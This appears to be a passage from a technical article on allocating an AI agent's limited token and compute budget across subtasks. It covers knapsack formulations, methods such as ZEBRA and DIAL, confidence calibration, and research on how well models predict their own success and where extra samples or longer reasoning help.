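The agent also has to count the later work that a change would undo. If a recheck uses c tokens and has probability q of changing an answer that supports R tokens of later work, the expected total, including redone work, is c + qR tokens. For a 10,000-token recheck with a 30% chance of changing an answer that already supports 40,000 tokens of work, that total is 22,000 tokens. The agent should therefore check a shared definition before building on it.

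Deadlines complicate the choice further. *On Time, Within Budget* (2026) considers workflows in which several subtasks may become ready to run at once. The system has to choose a model and a number of parallel samples for each while tracking the money and time left. Under a deadline, it can be worth paying for parallel samples on a modest step only because later steps can't start until it finishes.

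### All-or-nothing subtasks

Some revisions are worth nothing until they are complete. Half of a database migration is no use, and a search that stops before it reaches the right table hasn't improved the figure. If vᵢ is the value of completing subtask i, cᵢ is its cost and zᵢ is 1 if the agent does it and 0 if it doesn't, the problem is the 0–1 knapsack:

maximise Σ vᵢzᵢ subject to Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ B, with each zᵢ either 0 or 1

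Choosing tasks by value per unit of budget can now fail badly. Suppose the budget is 5 units. One task is worth 1 and takes all 5 units, so its value per unit is 0.2. Two others are worth 0.3 each and take 1 unit each, so their value per unit is 0.3. A greedy agent does the two small tasks for a total value of 0.6 and can't use the remaining 3 units. The large task alone would have given it a value of 1.

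No shadow price solves this example either. The large task is worth doing only when the price is below 0.2 per unit, but then all three tasks are worth doing, and together they need 7 units, which is more than the budget. A single minimum return can't produce the best choice, because that choice leaves out two tasks with a better return than the one it includes.

A simple safeguard is to compare the greedy selection with the most valuable single task that fits the budget and keep whichever is worth more, which guarantees at least half of the optimal value. Dynamic programming gives an exact answer. It goes through the tasks one at a time and updates V(b), the best value achievable with each budget b. For a task that has value v and uses c of the budget, it replaces V(b) with v + V(b − c) if that is larger. For twenty countries and a budget of 50,000 tokens counted in thousands, this takes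 about 1,000 updates, which ordinary code does almost instantly.

An agent often has more than two options for a subtask, such as leaving Poland's figure alone, doing a quick recheck or running a full search. In the multiple-choice knapsack problem, each subtask has a list of options, each with the budget it uses and its expected score, and the agent must pick exactly one option from each list. Dong (2026) proposes this form for dividing test-time compute among queries in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. It suits the effort levels that model providers offer. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large instance. But dynamic programming works when the budget is a modest whole number of units, and Dong notes that prices give good approximations when the curves are well behaved.

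Listing complete options also handles increasing returns. Suppose the first 1,000 tokens spent on Poland add only 0.02 expected correct answers, but a 10,000-token search adds 0.4. If the shadow price is 0.03 per 1,000 tokens, an agent that considers only the next 1,000 tokens never starts the search. An agent that compares complete options runs it, because it gains 0.04 per 1,000 tokens. For the same reason, the list should include the three-vote batch that can reverse a 2–0 majority.

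Dependencies can be added to the knapsack problem as constraints. To choose an agent's tools and components, Dong adds zᵢ ≤ zⱼ when i requires j, and zᵢ + zⱼ ≤ 1 when the two are incompatible. The heat-pump agent could use the first constraint to correct Poland's figure only if it also runs the query about the trade association's definition, and the second to avoid running two searches that would find the same document.

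### Choosing the best of several options

Sometimes the company needs only the best option, so the agent doesn't have to score the rest accurately. Suppose the agent is choosing among three ways of forecasting next year's sales by testing them on past data. Their average scores so far are 80, 70 and 60, and individual tests are equally noisy for all three. The agent should run more tests on the top two, because it is more likely to confuse 80 with 70 than with 60. Neyman allocation would test all three equally because their tests are equally noisy.

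Optimal computing budget allocation is a rule for this problem that Chen introduced in 1996. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) gives it as follows. Let δᵢ be the gap between option i and the current leader. For options i and j other than the leader,

nᵢ/nⱼ = (σᵢ/δᵢ)²/(σⱼ/δⱼ)²

and the leader gets n = σ√(Σ nᵢ²/σᵢ²), where the σ outside the root is the leader's own and the sum runs over the other options. In the example, the second method's gap is half as large as the third's, so it gets four times as many tests. Out of 100 tests, about 45 go to the leader, 44 to the runner-up and 11 to the third. The rule approaches the best possible division as the budget grows. It needs the true averages and noise levels, so in practice the agent starts with a few tests of each option and recalculates the split as the estimates improve.

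Under the knowledge gradient rule, the agent calculates Howard's value of information for one more test of each option at each step and runs the test with the highest value. The rule therefore shares the weakness of one-step lookahead. According to *Review on Ranking and Selection*, it finds the true best option as the budget grows without limit, but that doesn't guarantee that an agent with six tests will find it.

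### ZEBRA: the model draws the curves and a solver splits the money

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, apply these rules to a language-model pipeline that writes a program in four phases: planning, breaking the plan into parts, writing the code and refining it. Before the pipeline starts, a controller model reads the task and estimates a response curve for each phase, and ordinary code calculates the split. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen leave the calculation to code partly because earlier research found that language models solve knapsack problems unreliably when the wording changes.

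Each curve has the form

f(x) = a(1 − e^(−bx))

where x is the money spent on the phase, a is the highest quality it can reach, and b is how fast it gets there. The controller doesn't estimate b directly. It estimates how many tokens the phase needs to reach about 50% of its potential quality and how many it needs to reach about 90%. Each estimate implies a value of b, and the code takes the geometric mean of the two and converts it from tokens to dollars using the price of the model that runs the phase. Setting the marginal gain equal to the shadow price then gives each phase's share:

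x = (1/b) · ln(ab/λ), or zero if ab is below λ

The code adjusts λ until the shares add up to the budget.

One version of ZEBRA adds up the four phases' contributions, and another treats the phases as a chain and multiplies their contributions. A plain product would be zero if any phase got no budget, so the chain version gives each phase a quality of 1 − ae^(−bx), where x is the phase's budget. A phase with no budget still has a quality of 1 − a, so the solver can give nothing to phases that matter little.

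The main test used 150 programming problems, divided equally into easy, medium and hard, with 15 runs of each. It compared the chain and additive versions with a controller that had the same information and chose the split itself. When the phases could use half of what the pipeline normally used, the chain version kept 94.4% of its unconstrained quality, the additive version 92.0% and the controller 88.1%. At 80% of normal use, the additive version kept 98.1% and the controller 94.3%. The methods did about equally well on easy problems at both budgets, so the advantage came from the medium and hard ones.

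When the model split the budget itself, it gave about half to refinement whether the problem was easy or hard. At half budget, ZEBRA gave refinement 30–45% on easy problems and 61–66% on the others. The model also gave the middle phases more than they could use and left 30% of its budget unspent, compared with about 20% for ZEBRA.

ZEBRA's fitted curves and its solver both contributed. When the controller received the curves but had to choose the split itself, the average score at half budget fell from 54.0 to 49.8 out of 100. An equal split scored 48.8. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also tested a much simpler rule, which gave each phase the same share of the smaller budget as it had used when the pipeline ran without a limit. This scored 52.9, about the same as the additive version's 52.6 and slightly below the chain version. A builder who runs one pipeline repeatedly and has records of past spending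 could start with this rule.

They also gave extra weight to the phases that others depend on, but this changed the budget shares by at most about two percentage points and didn't reliably change the scores. The weights were the quality ceilings already in the curves, so the experiment doesn't show whether better information about dependencies would help.

An equal split can also be the right choice. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the pipeline answers directly, researches sub-questions and then combines the results. The additive version of ZEBRA gave these phases 31%, 39% and 30% of the budget on average and kept 92.4% of the quality reached without a budget limit. An equal split kept 92.3% and cost about 30% less than ZEBRA because it didn't need a controller. The model's own split put 67% into the direct answer and kept 82.9%.

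The main practical objection is the controller's cost. In the programming test at half budget, estimating the curves cost about a third as much as the budget, and the headline results don't count this against the budget. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen did count it on HotpotQA, ZEBRA no longer had a significant advantage at half budget, though it kept one at 80%. On the programming problems, however, the chain version at half budget scored 4.1 points more than an equal split at 80%, which had 60% more to spend on the phases.

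The pipelines ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 2024 models far behind those available in late 2026. Newer controllers also beat their own direct splits, but the phases still ran on the older models, so the size of the gain may differ in a current agent.

ZEBRA also assumes that every phase has diminishing returns and that more spending never lowers the score. Across 18,000 runs, higher spending went with higher scores at every level of difficulty, but this was partly because the scoring used hidden tests to pick the best program from each run. When the score came from the last valid program instead, as it would for an agent without those tests, the chain version's average at half budget dropped from 54.0 to 48.4. That still beat the model's own split, which scored 45.8, but the drop shows that later revisions often replaced a better program with a worse one.

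Rough estimates of the curves are enough to divide the budget well, as long as they correctly show which parts of the particular task would gain from more work. Random errors of about 10% that pushed all the estimates for a task in the same direction made no significant difference, but errors of about 50% removed the advantage over the model's own split. Using another task's curves lowered the average score by 1.6 points, and assigning a task's curves to the wrong phases lowered it by 2.6.

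## Predicting which subtasks a revision would help

Even rough response curves have to show which subtasks would gain from more work. An agent rarely knows this in advance, so it has to predict the gain from signals.

### What the agent can observe

| Signal | What it measures | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate that its answer is right | A short reply, plus rereading the question and answer |
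| Token entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens | Nothing extra, if the interface reports probabilities |
| Disagreement between samples | How often fresh attempts reach different answers | Several full answers |
| Hidden-state probe | What a small classifier can detect in the model's internal activity | Little per answer, but it needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples |
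| Step count | How far the agent has got | Nothing |

Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i. It is 0.08 bits when the model gives one token a 99% chance and another 1%, and 1 bit when it gives two tokens 50% each. Those two tokens may just be different ways to phrase the same answer, so high entropy doesn't always mean doubt about the facts. A model's stated confidence is about the answer itself, but it depends on how the agent asks for it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words.

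Computing a signal can use more of the budget than the signal saves. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li and colleagues tested a method that took five votes at every step to decide whether extra computation was worthwhile. With no extra computation, a small Qwen model solved 60.5% of the programming problems. With the voting method, it solved 60.8% and used 6.0 times as many tokens as that baseline. When it did the extra computation at every step without voting, it solved 79.5% and used 3.65 times as many tokens as the baseline.

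### Calibration and ranking

Confidence can be informative in two separate ways. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It has good sensitivity if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The usual measure of sensitivity is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

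Suppose five of the twenty heat-pump figures are wrong, the agent can recheck five, and a recheck always fixes an error. One model assigns 75% confidence to every figure. It is perfectly calibrated, because 15 of the 20 are right, but its AUROC is 0.5, so the agent has to pick five figures at random and fixes 1.25 errors on average. Another model assigns 99% confidence to each right figure and 95% to each wrong one. It is badly overconfident about the wrong figures, but its AUROC is 1, so the agent can recheck the five figures with the lowest confidence and fix all five errors.

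Calibration still matters when the agent decides how many figures to revise. In the earlier example, a revision broke even when an answer had an 11% chance of being wrong, so an agent that took the overconfident model's 95% literally would revise nothing. If past answers with 95% confidence were usually wrong, the agent can lower that number and keep the ranking. No such correction helps with the model that gives 75% confidence every time. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) criticises expected calibration error, a common score, for missing this problem. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence scores nearly perfectly, even though its confidence doesn't help the agent decide which answers to trust.

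Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, measured how much ranking matters, using small models that choose commands in the video game Doom. Five of them agreed with a rule-based expert on 54–60% of commands, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The best-calibrated models had middling AUROCs. Bailo then handed each model's least confident 30% of decisions to a slower reasoning model. The improvement over handing on a random 30% closely followed the AUROC, with a rank correlation of 0.87. (Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two quantities rise together.)

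A signal can have a high overall AUROC and still be little help in choosing between similar subtasks. The model with the AUROC of 0.89 was confident in fights and at doors, which it handled well, and unsure about exits and items, which it handled badly. Within any one kind of situation, its AUROC was 0.52. A research agent can use such a signal to decide to recheck news articles before official statistics, but not to choose among ten news articles. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found a similar gap in a small Qwen agent. The agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 for comparisons between different tasks and 0.65 for comparisons between steps from repeated runs of the same task. Step count alone scored 0.75 on the second comparison.

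### How well models predict their own success

An agent that plans before it starts must estimate its chance of solving each subtask before attempting any. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested such estimates in Llama, GPT and Claude models. Each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately attempted them. The models either lacked reasoning or had it turned off, so they could not solve a task while making the estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for Claude models, which improved as their general capability rose.

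A further experiment offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered. After each attempt the model learned whether it had succeeded. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half and making a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

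The models that became profitable did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and they became only slightly better at ranking contracts by their chance of success. Their decisions were close to rational given their own estimates, so the problem was the estimates (monitoring) rather than how the models acted on them (control). Overconfidence reduced profits because a model had to judge whether its chance of success was above 50%. By contrast, an agent that can recheck exactly five answers will choose the same five even if it overestimates every answer's chance of being right by the same amount.

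Barkan and colleagues also had ten OpenAI and Claude models work on 499 tasks that involved fixing bugs in real software projects, updating their estimates after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models' rankings of the tasks improved in the early steps, then fell below their starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on the tasks they failed. Reasoning models did no better than the others. *Last Step Matters* (2026), which tested five models with between 27 billion and a trillion parameters, likewise concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long agent runs.

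Newer models are better calibrated, at least when answering questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 for the later Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark's one human tester had a gap of 5 points.

Models are still more overconfident on agent tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (October 2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a leading model with downloadable weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On the easier benchmark, the small models' Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) were between 0.30 and 0.40. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. One of the small models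 gave itself an 88% chance on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 made the same forecast for that task and succeeded 26 times.

An agent also has to predict how much of the budget a revision will use, and these forecasts can have the same weakness. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked two models how long they would take to rebuild various programs. Both answered about an hour and a half for most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, so it looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes and took 17.5. Neither model's forecasts varied much with the actual time, so they were little help in finding the quick jobs.

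Training can improve the ranking. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that several small models reached an AUROC of about 0.75 after training on whether they knew the answer. Even a model with a perfect AUROC of this kind would only rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

### Need without gain

An answer can be very likely to be wrong and still gain little from a revision. In the extreme case, the question has no answer, so no revision can help. Suppose one country publishes no sales data. Its figure has a 90% chance of being wrong, but a recheck repairs only 1% of such errors. Another country's figure has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a recheck repairs 60% of such errors. If the damage rate is 5% for both, the repair-and-damage rule puts the gain at 0.004 for the first country and 0.145 for the second. An agent that ranks answers by their chance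 of being wrong would recheck the first country's figure, even though rechecking the second has a much larger gain.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, measured need and gain on the same problems. They gave 4,181 competition mathematics problems to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and had it solve each one in four ways:

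- a single attempt, which used about 18,000 tokens on average
- repeated self-correction, about 48,000
- a team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, about 402,000
- a group discussion among several copies of the model, about 622,000.

After the single attempt, the model estimated the chance that its answer was right. This estimate ranked failures well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but was much worse at finding the problems where a particular token-intensive method was worth using. For problems that only the group discussion could solve, its average precision (roughly the share of selected problems that are true cases) was 0.10, compared with 0.04 for a random ranking. The estimate therefore had some value, but most of the problems it selected would have been poor uses of 622,000 tokens.

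Confidence did help with the simpler choice of whether to go beyond a single attempt. Yang and colleagues tried a rule that used self-correction whenever the model's confidence before answering was below 70%. It solved 78.0% of the test problems with 45,000 tokens per problem, compared with 73.8% and 71,300 tokens when the model itself chose among the four methods. The rule worked because most failures were repairable. The single attempt failed on 43% of problems, but 83% of those were solved by at least one of the other methods, so a problem that the single attempt would fail was usually one where more work could help.

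Difficulty is a poor substitute for expected gain when hard tasks are out of reach. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software projects, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.78 between a task's difficulty and its gain from extra computation. The hardest bugs gained almost nothing. Two models' forecasts of difficulty, based only on the bug reports, had almost no correlation with gain, and allocating by them did about as well as allocating at random. By contrast, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that hard tasks gained most, with accuracy rising by 9.0 points from 8.4%, while easy tasks gained little. A builder therefore can't tell whether harder subtasks deserve more or less of the budget without testing how much the extra work improves them.

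People studying for a test face the same choice. In Nelson and Narens's theory, as Oh and Gobet restate it, a learner sets a target level of mastery. Someone who studied every item to that level would spend the most time on the hardest ones. In 2000, Lisa Son and Janet Metcalfe reported that people under time pressure often favoured easier items. Metcalfe and Nate Kornell later proposed that people study in a "region of proximal learning", skipping what they already know, starting with the easiest items they haven't yet learned, and moving on when they stop making progress. Learners who do this are allocating their time roughly by marginal gain.

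### When the same signal changes meaning

Many methods for saving computation assume that more uncertainty means more to gain from extra computation. Li and colleagues tested this in six environments with three small models. At any step, the agent could take its proposed action or use extra computation to find a better one. In most environments, it simulated each of five candidate actions five times for three steps and took the one with the highest average score. For programming, it wrote three complete programs and used the first that passed the tests. For online shopping, it simulated three complete sequences of actions. The gain was the final result from the action this process chose minus the final result from the original action.

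The table gives the rank correlation between token entropy and gain in four of the environments:

| Environment | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-fact questions) | −0.327 | +0.184 | −0.346 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | −0.119 | −0.156 | +0.428 |
| APPS (programming) | +0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |

On FEVER, extra computation helped Llama most at high-entropy steps, but those were the steps where it helped Phi least. WebShop was the only environment where the correlation between entropy and benefit had the same sign for all three models. In the other two environments, a household text game and a crafting game, the household game had a correlation of −0.290 for Qwen, but most of the other results were weak or based on too little data.

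Li and colleagues explain the reversals with a two-source model, which assumes that every environment mixes two types of state. In a "decision-difficult" state, the model has the information it needs but hesitates between several workable options. Simulating them reveals the best, so more entropy means more gain. In an "intervention-unsuitable" state, the model lacks evidence or has misread the situation. The simulations start from the same poor information and can amplify the mistake, so more entropy means less gain. With U for gain and H for entropy:

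decision-difficult: U = βH + noise

intervention-unsuitable: U = −αH + noise

Both α and β are positive. If a fraction p of the states is intervention-unsuitable, the overall correlation is roughly

ρ ≈ β − (α + β)p

The correlation between entropy and gain changes sign when the fraction of unsuitable states, p, equals β/(α + β). For example, if α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the correlation is +0.2 when 20% of states are unsuitable, zero at 40%, and −0.3 at 70%. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which the trend in a whole population differs from the trend within its parts. The fraction depends on the model as well as the task, because one model may have the knowledge needed to settle a claim while another does not. Entropy alone isn't enough to predict the gain, since two states with the same entropy can have opposite gains.

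The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When the researchers gave the Qwen agent the correct evidence for HotpotQA questions, the correlation rose from −0.041 to +0.311, as the two-source model predicts. But it also rose, to +0.119, when they withheld evidence, although the two-source model predicts a fall. The −0.041 for unaltered questions is also far from the −0.327 in the main results. The sign changes are better supported than the explanation, because the ones on HotpotQA, FEVER and APPS persisted when the researchers rescaled entropy in several ways to make the models comparable.

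### DIAL: learning the direction from paired trials

DIAL, the method that Li and colleagues propose, learns from data when extra computation helps. It first runs the agent for 50 episodes in an environment, using a coin flip at each step to decide whether to try the extra computation. When it tries it, DIAL saves the state and simulates both the original action and the new one from there. It labels the step 1 if the new action scores higher and 0 if it doesn't. The coin flip matters because data collected only at uncertain steps couldn't show whether extra computation helps more when the agent is confident.

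DIAL then fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The inputs are the step count, token entropy, the amount of evidence collected, the number of available actions and whether the agent is about to finish, plus up to five features that a language model suggests for the task. A penalty on the weights removes inputs that don't help. In use, the agent runs the extra computation when

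sigmoid(w·φ + b) > 0.5

Here φ is the list of inputs, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability. The sign of each weight, which DIAL learned, shows whether a higher value of that input raises or lowers the probability. The calculation needs no further calls to the model.

DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of the 18 combinations of environment and model, compared with six methods that use a fixed rule. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 95.2% against 95.0% for Qwen on HotpotQA. DIAL more clearly reduced token use compared with running the extra computation at every step. On WebShop, it succeeded 43.8% of the time with 2.5 times the tokens of an agent that never ran the extra computation, while running it at every step gave 43.0% with 5.6 times the tokens.

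Li and colleagues reversed the sign of every weight to test whether the direction mattered. Success fell by 37 points on both FEVER and HotpotQA and by 23 on WebShop, but by less than 3 in the other three environments. They describe a wrong-direction gate as worse than no extra computation. This held on FEVER, where success fell to 13.0%, compared with 37.0% for an agent that never used extra computation. On HotpotQA and WebShop, the reversed gate still did better than that agent.

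Entropy alone barely predicted whether the extra computation would help, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56 in the four environments that had enough data. The best single signal scored 0.74 to 0.90, a combination of signals 0.74 to 0.92, and a hidden-state probe 0.79 to 0.99. The best single signal was often step count, which takes no extra computation to obtain. One such signal can therefore provide much of the achievable predictive power, as long as it is known whether higher values mean more or less benefit.

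DIAL has several limits. Its simulations use the environment's own score to choose between actions. A game or a test suite can provide such a score, but a research agent usually doesn't have one. In the crafting game, extra computation was harmful on average, and the Qwen agent succeeded less often with DIAL (23.3%) than with no extra computation (29.8%). The token counts exclude the 50 training episodes. On FEVER, the paper gives two success rates for always running the extra computation, 59.8% and 99.8%. Depending on which is correct, DIAL's 49.8% success rate achieves either more than half of the possible improvement or a fifth of it. The three models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the directions in the table can't be used to predict those of a current frontier model.

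### Building a predictor from past revisions

A builder can use the same approach without a simulator, as long as some subtasks have known answers. The heat-pump agent could work on figures from three years ago, which can now be checked against official statistics. The builder takes a random sample of the agent's findings and records the signals for each, such as the type of source and the model's stated confidence. The agent then revises every finding in the sample, including those that look sound. For each, the builder records whether the revision corrected the answer, made it worse or made no difference, and how many tokens it used.

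The predictor should be simple because repairs and damage are rare. In the earlier example, revising 100 answers repaired only 12 and spoiled three or four, so the average gain of 0.085 has a standard error of about 0.04. If the builder splits those answers into two equal groups, their average gains have to differ by about 0.15 to be convincing. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate an average gain for each of two or three types of source, or to fit a logistic regression on one or two signals. With several hundred revisions, the builder can add more types or signals.

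The builder should test the predictor on findings that weren't used to fit it, and compare it with revising at random and with revising the least confident answers. If it beats both, the agent can multiply each predicted gain by the finding's weight in the final result, divide by the tokens the revision is expected to use, and revise the highest-scoring findings first. Separate predictors for rechecks, searches and longer reasoning are worth having when there is enough data, since one search may fix a figure that a recheck can't.

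The change of sign on FEVER between Phi and Llama is a reason to refit the predictor whenever the model changes. A new type of task or a new revision prompt can also change the gains. DIAL has an optional mode for environments that drift. In this mode, it initially overrides its own decision at random 10% of the time, reduces this rate to zero over 100 episodes, and refits every 30 episodes. Li and colleagues advise against this mode in stable environments because a random override can trigger harmful computation. An agent that only revises answers can avoid this harm by recording the results of the random revisions but keeping the original answers, though the revisions still use tokens.

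## Deciding where to spend extra samples and longer reasoning

Adding computation is the easiest kind of revision to study, because a model can repeat it thousands of times on questions with known answers. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming. An agent can use the extra computation to sample several answers in parallel and select one, or to reason for longer.

Extra samples and longer reasoning improve accuracy in different ways. With parallel samples, each further sample adds less to the chance that at least one is right, as in the repair example. A long piece of reasoning may achieve nothing until it reaches an answer. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the token limit of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and found that accuracy followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed near zero while the limit was too short for a solution,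 rose steeply once solutions began to fit, and then levelled off. If a problem needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a limit of 1,000 produces no answer, whereas running half of a planned batch of samples still produces some.

A model can also reason past the point where it would normally stop. The method in *s1* (2025) adds the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to finish, which often makes it check its work. This raised one 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, a gain of about two of the test's 30 problems.

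### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one sample is right, and accuracy is the share for which the agent's chosen answer is right. They are equal if the agent has a perfect checker, such as a complete test suite. Otherwise the agent has to rely on an imperfect selector, such as a majority vote, a model trained to score answers, or another language model acting as judge. Accuracy falls below coverage whenever the selector picks a wrong answer when a right one is among the samples.

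Suppose the coding agent's checker accepts 90% of correct repairs and 10% of incorrect ones. The agent samples repairs until the checker accepts one, and keeps the last repair if the checker accepts none. Each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a correct repair for the date converter and a 5% chance for the scheduler.

| Most samples allowed | Date converter: coverage | Date converter: accuracy | Scheduler: coverage | Scheduler: accuracy |
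|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 76% | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 56% | 29% |

If the checker accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability f, accuracy approaches a ceiling as the number of samples grows:

pa / [pa + (1 − p)f]

The ceiling is 79% for the date converter and 32% for the scheduler. The scheduler's ceiling is low because incorrect repairs outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1, so most repairs that pass the check are wrong. An agent that allocates samples by coverage will therefore give too many to hard subtasks. Majority voting is even more limited, since more samples help only if the right answer is the most common one.

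High coverage can mean little when questions have few possible answers. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) reports that coverage on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, rose from 65.2% with one sample to 85.9% with eight. Eight random guesses per question would include the right answer on 90% of questions, but picking one of those guesses at random would be right only 25% of the time.

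The gap between coverage and accuracy is also large in practice. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its figures imply that coverage was about 60% with 16 samples per problem. Accuracy was about 34% when a learned scorer chose the answer.

### Early work on test-time compute

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how best to use a given amount of compute on each question. They tested PaLM 2-S*, an older Google model, on MATH problems. The model couldn't revise or check its own work well enough, so they fine-tuned one version to revise wrong answers and trained another to score each step of a solution.

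"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" (Snell et al., 2024) sorted questions into five levels of difficulty by the model's success rate over 2,048 samples, then found the best strategy for each level on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Easier questions tended to gain more from successive revisions, and harder ones from parallel samples or a search guided by a model that scores each step. Choosing the strategy by difficulty matched best-of-N, which takes N samples and keeps the one with the highest score, with about a quarter of the compute. On questions that the model sometimes solved, extra compute could also help it beat a model 14 times larger, but the hardest questions gained very little.

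The saving excludes the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty. Snell and colleagues also tested a version that used a learned scorer's ratings instead of the known answers, but it needed the same samples. They acknowledge this extra computation and leave it to future work.

In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the marginal gain from further samples on each question, then used its predictions to divide a batch's samples among the questions. Zuo and Zhu object that training this extra model also takes compute.

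Later results have made the specific advice from this period outdated. Current reasoning models can think at length without special fine-tuning. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy depends heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty, so a builder can't reuse the strategies that suited PaLM 2. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found no single strategy that works best in all cases. Newer allocation methods also estimate difficulty with far fewer samples per question.

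### Learning difficulty while sampling

Zuo and Zhu treat allocation as a bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options and learns about each one only by trying it. Each question is an option, and choosing it produces one more response and a score for that response. In many bandit problems the aim is to find the options with the highest average payoff, which here would be the easy questions. Zuo and Zhu instead want one good response to as many questions as possible, so a solved question has no further value. Their basic algorithm has four steps:

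1. Put every question in an active set.
2. Generate one new response to each active question and score it.
3. Keep the best response to each question, and remove the question from the active set if its score reaches a threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or the active set is empty.

The algorithm uses failures to estimate how hard each question is. Suppose the agent starts with no information about a question, so it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After m failed samples, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(m + 2), which is 50% at the start, 33% after one failure and 10% after eight. All the active questions have the same number of failed samples, so they have the same expected gain, and the greedy allocation gives each of them one more sample.

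Suppose twenty questions have success rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 100%. A question with success rate p needs 1/p samples on average, so the algorithm needs about 72 samples on average to solve them all. Giving every question the 20 samples that the hardest one needs on average would take 400. Zuo and Zhu prove that, up to logarithmic factors, these totals are the budgets the two approaches need to solve every question with high probability.

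However, a question that the model can never solve stays active and uses up a sample in every round. Zuo and Zhu limit this waste by capping the samples per question. They also tested a rule that favours questions whose responses vary more, as measured by entropy, and questions with few samples so far. The test used questions that the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve with 16 samples, and counted a question as unsolvable if 500 samples produced no right answer. The entropy rule gave more samples to the solvable questions and clearly beat both the basic algorithm and an equal split. It worked because the model often gave incomplete or badly formatted responses to the unsolvable questions, which lowered their entropy. A stronger model may fail in other ways, and entropy can mean different things for different models, so a builder should test the rule before relying on it.

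The table shows percentage-point gains over an equal split at the budgets that Zuo and Zhu highlight, with the average number of samples per question in brackets.

| Model and test | Gain in coverage | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 10.7 (16) | 2.5 (16) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 11.1 (8) | 1.4 (16) |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 10.8 (16) | 3.3 (8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, LiveCodeBench | 10.0 (8) | 10.0 (8) |

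The two Llama models gained far less in accuracy than in coverage because a learned scorer chose their answers. Qwen's accuracy gain was one problem out of 30. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the algorithm could check each response exactly, so coverage and accuracy were the same. A coding agent with a good test suite is in a similar position. An agent that selects answers with a weak scorer should expect accuracy gains closer to those of the Llama models.

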